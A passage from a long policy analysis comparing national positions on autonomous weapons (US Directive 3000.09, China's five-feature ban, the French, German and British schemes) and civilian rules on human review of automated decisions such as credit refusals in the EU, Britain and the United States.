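| Land mine or cyber weapon | Outside the directive | No |

The exemption for supervised defence covers only "materiel" targets, such as missiles and vehicles, so a sentry gun that selected people would need review. A weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes also needs review. However, whether a weapon needs review depends on how the Pentagon intends it to function, and Tan describes weapons that are capable of full autonomy but fielded as semi-autonomous. For these weapons, a later software or policy change might matter more than a hardware change.

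Officials can also waive the review. Human Rights Watch (2023), an advocacy group that supports a treaty, calls this a significant loophole. It is hard to tell how much the review restrains anyone. Horowitz confirmed before the 2023 revision that no part of the Pentagon had triggered the full process, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*. When campaigners asked again in January 2023, an official would not comment "on individual weapons systems", Human Rights Watch reported. The absence of reviews might mean that the Pentagon was cautious about autonomy or that its projects were exempt.

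### Why the directive doesn't require a human in the loop

US policy does not require a human to approve every attack, though many people believe it does. A Pentagon official encouraged this belief in June 2026 by telling a reporter that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The official's statement is wrong if "in the loop" has its usual meaning, which is that a human approves each attack.

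The tank-hunting drone could pass every step above and then attack a tank that no person had seen. The human judgment would lie in the decision to send it to that valley at that hour with those instructions. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress, explains that the directive requires human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and that the weapon can then operate autonomously. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* points out that the phrase "human in the loop" does not appear in the 2012 version.

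The official may have meant only that a person always decides to use the weapon. But in that sense a soldier who lays a mine is also a human in the loop, and the phrase no longer distinguishes weapons that treaty supporters would prohibit from weapons that nobody objects to.

### Whether the directive is still in force

The 2023 directive still appears to be in force in December 2026. On 5 June, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days. The Pentagon had published no replacement by early December, but missing the deadline does not cancel the existing directive.

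The order gives few details of the planned changes. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) calls for "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, and for annual reviews of the directive. It also requires the update to fit a wider policy of faster adoption and fewer barriers to deployment. That policy calls for systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. A system with a human on the loop could meet that definition. Horowitz, who has since left the Pentagon, told NOTUS that possible changes did not greatly worry him because the military would want reliable weapons. Some Democratic senators fear the changes will weaken safeguards, and bills in Congress would put parts of the directive into law.

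The directive's procedures also need people to carry them out. In February 2026, the Pentagon office that oversees the responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). Liang notes that the Pentagon also asked to cut the budget of its operational testing office by two-thirds. Meanwhile, it is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, which should begin operating by October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

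### Whether autonomy could reduce civilian harm

If autonomous weapons would spare civilians, a treaty that delayed them would lead to more civilian deaths. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, made the best-known version of this argument in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010). He began with how people behave in war. In a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in 2006, about a tenth of soldiers and marines reported mistreating civilians, for example by hitting them or damaging their property unnecessarily.

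A robot could avoid several causes of such harm. It wouldn't be angry about a friend's death or want revenge. It could combine information from several sensors faster than a person can, and it wouldn't ignore evidence that contradicted an earlier assessment. Arkin particularly stressed that a robot has no need to protect itself. A soldier who sees a figure in a dark doorway may shoot because waiting could be fatal, but a robot could wait to find out whether the figure was armed, even at the risk of being destroyed.

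Arkin's claim was about what future robots might achieve, mostly in narrow situations. Arkin later supported a moratorium while researchers found out whether robots could achieve it. The claim is therefore a reason against a permanent ban, but little reason to field these weapons now.

US diplomats have argued more broadly that existing technology can help protect civilians. *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies*, a 2018 US working paper, gives examples from military practice, including munitions that destroy or deactivate themselves, software that estimates the damage a strike will do, and systems that shoot down incoming rockets so that troops have less need to return fire at once. The November 2026 paper likewise argues that appropriate autonomous functions can reduce the risk to civilians "as compared to weapons without such capabilities".

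That comparison mixes the effects of autonomy with those of other technology. A shell can deactivate itself, and so spare a child who finds it years later, without selecting its own target. Damage-estimation software can help even when a human makes every decision. A remotely piloted drone can already wait at the doorway, since its pilot is in no danger. Most of the benefit of waiting comes from having no soldier there, rather than from letting the machine decide when to shoot.

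A machine's lack of emotion also helps less than it might seem to, because people choose its instructions. The Lieber Institute's commentary discusses Lavender, an Israeli system that proposed people as targets in Gaza. Operators reportedly spent about twenty seconds on each person, and the rules allowed up to twenty civilian deaths for a low-ranking fighter. A machine that applied the same limit without anger would be permitted to kill as many civilians. Lavender is also poor evidence for the treaty camp's claims about autonomy, because people approved the strikes.

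Precision has a similar limit. Early in the 2026 war with Iran, the United States mistakenly hit a girls' school that its data listed as a military facility, because the data were out of date, according to NOTUS. A more accurate missile would still have hit the school. Autonomy would have helped only if the weapon could have recognised the school and called off the attack.

A fair test would use the same munition and mission throughout and vary only whether a person or the weapon selects the target. Both would face the same scenes, including civilians near tanks, soldiers surrendering and an enemy trying to fool the sensors. Evaluators would count both wrongful attacks and justified attacks that were missed, because counting only wrongful attacks would give a perfect score to a weapon that never fires. They would then have to check the results against combat records that include the total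 number of attacks as well as the failures.

No military is known to have published a comparison like that. Arkin's survey shows that soldiers do wrong, but it doesn't show that machines would do better, and the US working papers give plausible examples without measuring the difference. Critics don't have the comparison either, so they can't show that autonomous weapons would generally kill more civilians. The claim is technical in the sense used earlier, and armed forces could test it much more than they have in public.

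### Whether existing law is enough

The United States has held since at least 2017 that the law of war provides a "robust and appropriate framework" for all weapons, a phrase from its working paper *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), which has the same title as the directive. Much of this is right. An officer who sends a weapon that can't tell tanks from tractors into farmland is probably already breaking the law, even without a new treaty.

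The United States acknowledges that applying the law is harder. It told the September 2026 meeting that the expert group had not had time to agree on how existing rules apply to the use of these weapons, or on when a modified weapon needs a new review. *US Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) proposed clarifying the rules by looking at how militaries have used autonomous functions. That would keep the rules practical, but it would also give the most influence to states that already have such weapons, because their practice would become the evidence of what the law allows.

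The argument also depends on states checking their own weapons. Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Lawyers reviewing an artillery shell can study its blast and fragments, but to review the tank-hunting drone they need to know how often it mistakes a tractor for a tank, in what light and on what terrain. Their review can be no better than the test data, which a software update may make obsolete.

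Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) stresses that these reviews are a legal duty for many states. But of the five governments discussed here, only Russia is a party to the protocol. The United States reviews its weapons under its own policy. Only a minority of states worldwide are known to have a regular review procedure, and they rarely publish the results.

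Secret national reviews can still prevent unlawful weapons. A conscientious legal adviser might reject the drone or limit it to deserts without the public ever hearing about it. But secret reviews can't reassure anyone else. Neither India nor Pakistan can tell whether the other's reviewers asked hard questions. The voluntary exchanges that India and the United States favour would help if states shared test methods and the reasons for their decisions. Descriptions of procedure would help much less. Campaigners got no more than that from the official who wouldn't tell them whether any weapon had been through senior review.

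Existing law is therefore better at stating what attackers may do than at checking whether they comply. A treaty would not automatically improve the checking, since it could leave the same national reviews in place.

### Whether specific rules would last

The five governments reply that a treaty could easily make things worse. The November US paper argues that states can adopt and update non-binding rules faster as technology changes. A treaty would also create separate legal regimes, because it would bind only the countries that ratified it. According to Breaking Defense (2023), the State Department was concerned that a treaty would hobble useful applications in countries that complied. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, told NOTUS that AI policy could be outdated within six months.

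The history of submarine warfare offers some support for this argument. A 1936 protocol required submarines to put a merchant ship's crew in a place of safety before sinking the ship. The rule was humane and clear, but a submarine that surfaced to follow it lost the main protection that made it useful. Germany, Britain and the United States all sank merchant ships without warning during the Second World War.

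But detailed rules don't always fail. In 1995 the parties to the CCW banned laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, before any army had fielded them widely, and the ban has held up well. Armies could achieve the same military purpose in other ways, so they gave up little by complying. Whether a rule lasts seems to depend more on how much states must give up than on how specific it is.

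Rules on autonomous weapons can also be general enough to still apply as technology changes. A requirement that users be able to foresee a weapon's effects doesn't depend on any particular sensor or algorithm. For example, the central standard in US Directive 3000.09 has stayed the same since 2012 despite huge changes in AI. The United States can't easily argue both that its own broad standard still works and that any international standard would soon be obsolete.

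The objection that an enemy may not comply applies to all law, including the existing law that the five governments defend. An enemy that ignores a new treaty may also ignore the rule of distinction, and a non-binding code puts even less pressure on it. The objection is much stronger where breaking a rule brings a large military advantage and nobody can detect the breach, because an army that waits for human approval might then lose to one that has secretly stopped waiting. It is strongest against a rule requiring approval of every shot, and much weaker against a ban on weapons whose effects their own users can't predict, because an army gains little from a weapon that may attack the wrong side.

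## The case for a narrow ban or for rules in two tiers

China, France and Germany all propose to prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. Diplomats call this the two-tier approach, and the ICRC's plan has the same structure. The proposals differ greatly. China would prohibit only weapons that combine five particular features, and would let each country decide how to regulate the others. France and Germany would prohibit a slightly different set of weapons and want states to agree on common rules for those that remain legal. Britain uses similar vocabulary but has been less willing to negotiate.

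### China's five features

China gave the expert group its definition of LAWS in April 2018. Bode, Huelss and colleagues (2023), in *Prospects for the Global Governance of Autonomous Weapons*, quote it in full. It has five parts:

- **Lethality.** The weapon carries enough explosive, or has other sufficient means, to kill.
- **Full autonomy.** No human intervenes or exercises control "during the entire process of executing a task".
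- **No means of termination.** Once the weapon has started, nobody can stop it.
- **Indiscriminate effect.** It kills and maims "regardless of conditions, scenarios, and targets".
- **Self-evolution.** It learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

That same month, the Chinese delegation said it wanted a new protocol to ban the use of fully autonomous weapons. It told the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) that the ban should not cover development or production, so a country could still build and stockpile these weapons.

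China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) sorted weapons into two categories. Weapons with all five features are "unacceptable", and states could prohibit them by treaty, as they did blinding lasers. "Acceptable" weapons may be highly autonomous, but humans must be able to suspend them at any time, and the weapons must comply with the law of war. Each country would choose its own measures to ensure this.

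The ban would cover very few weapons. China already has loitering munitions, which circle over an area before diving on a target. Bode and colleagues name three models, the CH-901, WS-43 and CM-501, that can reportedly fly by themselves and identify and locate targets. Suppose a successor searches a ten-kilometre square for armoured vehicles and attacks any it finds. One version has a radio link that lets an operator watch and call off the attack. The other has no link because its designers expected the enemy to jam it. The software in both versions does not change after it leaves the factory.

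| Feature | Munition with a link | Munition without a link |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | Yes | Yes |
| Full autonomy | No, an operator supervises | Yes, if the "task" begins at launch |
| No means of termination | No | Yes |
| Indiscriminate effect | No, it looks for armoured vehicles | No, it looks for armoured vehicles |
| Self-evolution | No | No |
| Within China's ban? | No | No |

Even if the munition without a link often mistook tractors for tanks, it would probably escape the ban, because it would still search for a particular kind of target. To bring it within the ban, engineers would have to make it attack regardless of target and learn in ways they hadn't foreseen. Adding a working stop button would then take it outside the ban again. The law of war already forbids indiscriminate attacks, and few commanders would want a weapon that might learn to attack their own troops.

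But the munition without a link isn't "acceptable" either, since nobody can suspend it. It falls between China's two categories, as would many weapons that cannot be recalled after launch. As a binding international rule, the requirement to be able to suspend a weapon at any time would be stricter than the US directive, which lets some weapons attack without further contact. But China would leave the measures to each country, so other states would have little basis for objecting to a lax interpretation.

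### China's reasons

China favours a narrow ban. It divides an attack into observation, orientation, decision and action, and argues that a machine can perform some of these steps by itself without making the attack indiscriminate. A reconnaissance drone, for example, can be highly autonomous without killing anyone. China therefore thinks a general ban could weaken legitimate defence and interfere with peaceful uses of the same technology. It also thinks talks on a narrow subject are more likely to produce an agreement, because more governments will find something to object to if the talks cover more technologies.

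Unlike Russia and the United States, China has argued that existing law is not enough. In 2016 it called for a binding protocol "to fill the legal gap". Bode and colleagues report that China doubts national weapons reviews are sufficient and worries about advanced states using autonomous weapons to start wars or "pursue hegemony". China worries mainly about the United States. Many Chinese analysts saw the quick US victory over Iraq in 1991 and later US drone campaigns as signs that the United States would lead in this technology. A ban could restrain a rival that China expects to develop such weapons first.

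This helps explain why Chinese delegates reject the criticism that their definition is narrow. In interviews quoted in *China's position on autonomous weapons*, an online forum post, they said that rapid advances could soon produce weapons with no human oversight, especially in countries like the United States. They may be right, but their reply addresses only one or two of the definition's five features. China's ban would not cover an American weapon with no human oversight if the weapon could distinguish military targets from civilian ones.

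### The charge of strategic ambiguity

Elsa Kania, an American analyst of the Chinese military, suspected that the vagueness was useful to China. She suggested that China might want to put pressure on democracies, whose armed forces are more sensitive to public opinion, while keeping its own options open. *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Kania, 2018) points out that on the day China announced its support for a ban, its air force released details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms. The Chinese military's dictionary also defined an "artificial intelligence weapon" much more broadly, as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically.

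Later writers have made similar criticisms. In the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), Gerald Mako notes that China had not changed the five-part threshold by the end of the 2025 talks, and calls China's position comfortable and low-risk. In *China and the Ethics of Military AI* (2026), Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson surveyed Chinese official, military and academic writing. They found a real debate about ethics, but also a strategic use of ambiguity to balance international cooperation against national security.

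A less calculating explanation is that Chinese institutions want different things. Qiao-Franco and Bode (2023), in *Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Practices of Human–Machine Interaction*, trace the country's ambivalence to competing practices in its economy, science, defence and diplomacy. Kania also gives a reason to believe China is sincere about human control. Its military answers to the Communist Party, centralises command and hesitates to give even human officers much freedom. But a government can want tight control over its own weapons and still not want other countries to set the rules.

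China's recent statements are consistent with either explanation. In October 2025 the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons* (2025) supported negotiating a binding instrument "when the conditions are mature". States would first have to agree on a working characterisation of the weapons and on the scope of regulation. About a week later, China abstained in the First Committee's vote on the General Assembly resolution. In June 2026 its disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, said that all relevant weapon systems should remain under human control at all times, according to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026).

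In September 2026 the expert group agreed on a characterisation, which met part of China's condition. China welcomed the group's report, but the United Nations transcript shows that it then asked only for a "mutually acceptable mandate", while Brazil, Mexico and others asked for negotiations. This makes the charge of strategic ambiguity somewhat more plausible but doesn't prove it, because states still disagreed about the scope. China could answer its critics by explaining which rules apply to weapons that fall between its two categories.

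### Fully and partially autonomous weapons in the French scheme

France also separates weapons it would ban from weapons it would regulate, but it bases the distinction on who controls the mission. In French policy, a fully autonomous weapon acts without human supervision and outside the chain of command. It can set its own objectives, or change its mission or its rules for opening fire, without anyone's approval. France says it will not build such weapons. A partially autonomous weapon may find, identify and attack targets by itself, but only after commanders have assessed the situation, given it those tasks and set limits that it cannot change. The ethics committee that advises the French defence ministry endorsed this distinction in 2021.

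A drone that a commander sends to destroy tanks in one valley is partially autonomous, even if no human sees the tanks before it strikes. It would be fully autonomous if, after finding no tanks, it could decide by itself to attack trucks in the next valley. In September 2026, France said the expert group still needed to discuss limits on a weapon's ability to modify its own mission parameters. It also wanted more work on testing, accountability and the legal review of modified weapons.

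France, Germany and several other European states jointly proposed rules in two tiers in 2022. They would outlaw weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command. For other weapons with autonomous functions, they would require appropriate human control, human accountability and measures to reduce risk. In 2018, German delegates had treated the ability to learn and develop self-awareness as an essential attribute of an autonomous weapon, a definition that would have excluded every weapon that then existed.

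The European ban covers some weapons that China's does not. The European proposal would outlaw an unsupervised weapon that set its own missions, even if it attacked only enemy soldiers, whereas China's ban would not cover it because its effects were not indiscriminate. However, commanders have little use for a weapon that ignores orders, so the European ban would probably also stop few real projects. The rules for partially autonomous weapons therefore matter more than the ban. If those rules strictly limit where and for how long a drone may search, the European plan comes close to the ICRC's, although it lacks the ICRC's ban on targeting people. If they only repeat existing law, it comes close to the American position.

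### Britain's "context-appropriate human involvement"

Britain once had a futuristic definition too. Its 2017 military doctrine reserved the word "autonomous" for systems that could understand a commander's higher-level intent. A 2022 Ministry of Defence policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, focuses instead on what people must do. It requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. A person may supervise the weapon as it operates or control it by setting its operating limits beforehand.

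The ministry didn't require live supervision everywhere because, as is often argued, a ship may have to stop missiles faster than its crew can react. But an officer can't tell from the phrase how much involvement an attack in a city requires, and "appropriate levels of human judgment" in the US directive has the same weakness. In 2023 a House of Lords committee urged the government to adopt an operational definition of autonomous weapons, but the government declined.

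### Negotiating before deciding whether the result is binding

In 2018, France and Britain explicitly rejected negotiations on new law. France has since changed its position. In September 2025, France and Germany were among 42 states that said they were ready to negotiate "an instrument" on the basis of the Geneva draft, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*. Moyes (2025), in *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*, notes that Britain did not join them, although it often calls the CCW its preferred forum. A year later, Britain asked for a new mandate with broad support but did not specifically ask for negotiations.

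The word "instrument" can mean a treaty or a political code, so the written version of the joint statement, submitted by Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025), could list France and Germany together with Mexico and New Zealand, which want a binding treaty. If the parties had to agree first that the result would be binding, the United States or Russia could stop the negotiations before they began. If they agreed first that it would not be binding, treaty supporters might lose interest. In *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, Blanchard describes a debate stuck on whether the result should be binding.

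Singapore, which wrote a paper on the options with Belgium, France and Germany, gave another reason for patience in September 2026, saying that a binding treaty would hardly be effective if the states most able to develop and use these weapons stayed out. Norway and Switzerland aimed for binding rules but were open to combining them with non-binding ones. States could, for instance, put the prohibitions in a treaty and the advice on testing in guidelines, which would be easier to update.

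The CCW's parties have a precedent for starting negotiations without deciding whether the result will be binding. In 2002 they agreed to negotiate "an instrument" on unexploded munitions left behind after wars, and a year later they adopted a binding protocol. In 2023 they again left the question open, asking the expert group for elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", according to the United Nations transcript.

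This approach has a drawback, because negotiators cannot really separate the wording from its legal force. A government may accept a strict sentence in a voluntary code and fight the same sentence in a treaty. Treaty supporters could also weaken the text to keep the military powers involved, only to find that those powers will accept only a code.

### Whether definitions follow arsenals

Each government's definition leaves its own weapons lawful. China's ban does not cover its loitering munitions. The French navy's Exocet missile flies towards the expected position of an enemy ship, switches on its radar and homes in on a target. Commanders set its mission, so under France's definition it is partially autonomous at most. Germany's MANTIS guns can automatically shoot down rockets aimed at a base, and the German company Helsing makes the HX-2, an attack drone that can find its target again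 after losing its radio link. Neither weapon operates outside the chain of command. Britain's Brimstone missile can search for armoured vehicles in an area chosen in advance and destroy itself if it finds none. Choosing the area could count as context-appropriate involvement.

Governments may write definitions to protect weapons they already have, but a disinterested drafter would also spare many of them. Few treaty supporters want to ban guns that shoot down rockets, and the ICRC would allow autonomous attacks on tanks under strict limits. Officials also tend to reason from the weapons they know. A navy that has used automatic defences for decades has evidence about how they behave, while a diplomat from a country without them may be relying on ideas from films.

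Experience can also mislead officers, who may sincerely consider an arrangement adequate because they are used to it. Bode and colleagues argue that the way militaries design and use weapons gradually changes how much control they consider appropriate. The United States cites its Phalanx and Aegis air-defence systems as models of how people and machines should work together. But research summarised by Bode and colleagues suggests that air-defence operators often lack the understanding of the system and the awareness of the situation they need to question its output.

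Self-interest and experience would sometimes lead to different policies. A state guided by experience should be relaxed about weapons it has used for years and cautious about new ones, while one guided by self-interest should protect the weapons it hopes to build. China's wish to ban use but not development fits self-interest better, since experience with existing weapons gives no reason to permit the production of weapons that nobody may use. Britain may have refused to adopt a definition because it wants freedom of action, or because it sincerely believes that any definition would soon be out of date.

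France's position is harder to explain by its arsenal alone, because it moved from opposing new law to supporting negotiations while its armed forces were investing in more autonomy. But the ban it proposes covers only weapons it has already renounced, so it may have given up little by the change. States without advanced weapons also have interests at stake. Costa Rica, which has no army, gives up almost nothing by supporting a strict treaty and would gain some protection from it.

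Even clear proof of self-interest wouldn't show that a definition was wrong. A better test is how it handles a hard case, such as an army sending the munition without a link into a crowded town to hunt armoured vehicles. The Chinese ban would not cover this use. The French ban would not either, because a commander set the mission, and the British answer would depend on what human involvement an attack in the town required. All three governments could still call the attack disproportionate, but limits like the ICRC's would give an officer a clearer answer before launch.

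## Civilian law in the EU, Britain, the United States and China

Governments have argued for more than a decade about how much human control weapons need. Meanwhile, legislators have passed binding rules for automated systems that assess loan applications and insurance claims or recognise faces. These rules differ on when a person must be involved, and governments justify them differently.

Suppose someone applies online for a car loan. A credit agency's software computes a score, the bank's software compares it with a cut-off, and a refusal arrives a few seconds later. No employee has looked at the application. The table gives a rough summary of the applicant's legal position in December 2026.

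| Place | Must a human take part? | What the applicant can demand | Main reason for the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Yes, unless an exception applies | Information about the logic, human review, a chance to contest the refusal | Individual rights |
| Britain | Usually only if the applicant asks | Information about the decision, human review, a chance to contest the refusal | Growth and better services |
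| United States | No | Specific reasons, the credit score used, correction of errors in the credit file | Innovation, with liability after the fact |
| China | Not at first, but the applicant can reject a solely automated decision | An explanation, and a decision that a machine did not make alone | Social order and state responsibility |

### The European Union

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) reads the article as a prohibition, so a bank can break it even if the applicant never complains.

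There are three exceptions. A bank may fully automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract with the applicant, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the applicant has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the applicant has the right to human intervention, to give their view and to contest the decision. A human therefore reviews a refusal only if the applicant asks. Article 22 doesn't list the reviewer's powers, but guidance that EU data regulators adopted in 2018 calls for someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

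Lenders can try to avoid all this by arguing that somebody else made the decision. The CJEU dealt with that argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency, and she asked the agency what data it held on her. It disclosed her score and outlined its method, but kept the weight of each factor secret. It also said that its clients made the decisions.

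This left her with nobody to ask, because the agency, which knew how the score worked, said it had made no decision, and the lender that made the decision generally wouldn't know how the score worked. The court resolved this by holding that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases".

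The ruling makes it harder to escape Article 22 by having an employee click "confirm". A bank's records can show how often a low score leads to a refusal, but deciding how often is too often is partly a value judgement, and the court set no percentage. A high refusal rate among applicants with low scores also doesn't prove that employees are careless. If the scores are very accurate, a careful employee who studies every file will refuse nearly all of these applicants too.

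A second ruling, in 2025, concerned an Austrian customer who was refused a mobile phone contract that cost about ten euros a month. The court held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied in a form the customer can understand, and that handing over a formula is not enough. Companies such as SCHUFA can no longer simply refuse by claiming a trade secret, because a regulator or court must then see the information and weigh the company's interest against the customer's.

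Newer consumer-credit rules, which EU countries were due to apply from 20 November 2026, go further for many loans. They let the applicant demand an explanation and a human review whenever the credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data, so the applicant no longer has to prove that the decision was fully automated.

#### Oversight under the AI Act

The AI Act of 2024 approaches the problem from the design side. It classes software that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except software for detecting fraud. Article 14 requires the companies that supply high-risk systems to build them so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people assigned to this must be able, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

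- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all;
- stop the system safely.

Another article requires the bank to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. These rules do not require a person to look at each refusal. A bank could assign an employee to monitor a thousand decisions a day, with the power to reverse any of them, and the employee might never open this applicant's file. Article 14 gives overseers powers over the system, but the applicant's claim on the bank comes from the GDPR.

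The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have each confirmed it. But this requirement doesn't apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. The exception removes the safeguard where people may need it most, because police and border guards are among the most likely users and their mistakes can lead to arrest or deportation.

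#### When the high-risk duties apply

Most of these duties were to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them:

- **2 December 2027** for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including credit scoring and remote biometric identification.
- **2 August 2028** for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as lifts and medical devices.

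The regulation's preamble attributes the delay to late technical standards and unprepared national authorities, which threatened to raise the cost of compliance. The regulation also limits the duties for systems already in use. If a supplier puts a credit model on the market in November 2027, banks can keep using it without meeting Article 14 until someone significantly changes its design. The supplier can also sell more copies of the same model. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case, but private lenders have no such deadline.

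The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of decisions based on high-risk systems. *Article 86* on artificialintelligenceact.eu still shows the original starting date of August 2026, but the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so the right probably adds little for a loan applicant before then.

According to the CJEU, Article 22 is meant to protect people's rights and freedoms against the particular risks of automated processing, including discrimination. The postponement fits that purpose poorly, since an applicant refused in 2026 faces the same risks as one refused in 2028. The GDPR may also become more permissive. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting companies rely on the contract exception even when a human could have made the decision. The wider package containing that change was still awaiting approval in July 2026,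 according to Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*.

### Britain

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but later rewrote Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a bank can generally refuse a loan without human involvement if it provides safeguards. These provisions took effect on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards".

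The bank must tell the applicant about the decision, let them respond and contest it, and have a person intervene on request. Stricter conditions apply if the decision uses sensitive data, such as health records or ethnic origin.

These safeguards are nearly the same as those an EU bank must provide under the contract or consent exception. The main difference is that an EU bank must first show that an exception applies, while a British bank can usually rely on its ordinary legal grounds for using personal data. This might matter little to an applicant who knows the rules and asks for a review, but one who never asks is better protected in the EU, where the bank may have broken the law simply by automating the decision.

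*Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by the law firm Shoosmiths for London's councils, points out that human review has two separate functions in British law. It determines whether a decision was solely automated, and it is one of the safeguards people can demand if the decision was. Suppose a bank automates its decisions on applications but has an employee glance at each refusal for two seconds and approve it. If that counts as meaningful involvement, the decision is no longer solely automated, so the applicant loses the right to a proper review and is worse off than if no employee had been involved.

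In September 2026, the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop does not amount to meaningful involvement or intervention (UK Parliament, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, 2026). The committee thought a reviewer should be informed and independent enough to reach a view that isn't simply shaped by the machine's output. Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, adds that the reviewer needs permission to disagree and enough time to do so. Crick advises a government department on science but wrote in a personal capacity.

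The finding is advice to ministers and doesn't change the law. The committee and the 2025 Act agree that human involvement must be "meaningful", but neither settles how much time, information and independence is enough. The Act lets a minister decide by regulation whether particular arrangements count as meaningful involvement. A minister could use that power to adopt the committee's test or to accept the two-second glance as meaningful.

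The government's main reasons for the Act were growth and better public services. When it introduced the bill in October 2024, it predicted that the bill would boost the economy by £10 billion over ten years and save police and health workers a lot of time. Those estimates covered the whole bill, most of which has nothing to do with automated decisions, so they don't show how much growth comes from letting banks refuse loans without a human. Big Brother Watch, a privacy campaign group, told the committee's inquiry that the Act had "decimated" protections against automated decisions, according to Computer Weekly's *UK’s ‘deregulatory’ AI approach won’t protect human rights*.

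"Decimated" seems too strong for a law that keeps the right to human review. But its safeguards work only if organisations know they are making automated decisions. The Information Commissioner's Office, the British data regulator, spoke to 30 employers about automated recruitment between March 2025 and January 2026. It concluded that many employers were likely to be relying on solely automated decisions without realising it, as Chambers and Partners' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* reports. An employer that believes a human is deciding won't tell rejected candidates that they can ask for human review. Thirty employers is a small sample, and banks may be more careful because financial regulators watch them closely.

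The committee also wants a dedicated AI law with a new regulator. In July 2024, the government promised legislation for the most powerful AI models, but Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, notes that no AI bill had appeared more than two years later. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) says the government has focused on AI's benefits for growth but has also acted on some risks, particularly those to national security.

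### The United States

No US federal law gives people a general right to have a human review a machine's decision. But the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its regulations give credit applicants a right to reasons. A lender normally has to report its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses credit, it must either give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested" is specific enough, but "you failed to reach our score" is not.

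If the lender used a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act adds other duties. The lender must name the credit agency and disclose the score it used and the main factors that lowered it. The applicant can then get a free copy of the report and dispute any errors. The agency has to investigate, usually within 30 days, but the lender doesn't have to reconsider the loan.

The notice must also state that the credit agency did not make the decision. SCHUFA argued almost the same thing and lost. The American rules address the same gap by requiring the lender to pass on the score and the factors behind it, so an American applicant may learn more than a European one, and sooner, without having to ask. But an American applicant whose problem is a bad cut-off, rather than a wrong entry in the file, has no right to raise it with anyone at the bank.

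In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the US regulator for consumer finance, told lenders that they must give specific reasons for denying credit, even if their algorithm is too complex for them to identify any. In practice this discourages lenders from using models they can't explain, which limits AI autonomy even though the requirement doesn't mention human oversight.

The American approach relies on lawsuits and penalties after harm occurs, and leaves companies free to experiment until then. For example, a loan applicant who suspects discrimination by race or sex can sue the bank. It is difficult to prove that a bank intended to discriminate through an algorithm, so the more useful legal theory is disparate impact, under which a policy can be illegal because it disadvantages a protected group without good justification. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies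 to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. If the reason for not requiring safeguards in advance is that companies can be held liable afterwards, weakening that liability removes part of the justification.

#### Federal agencies and health insurers

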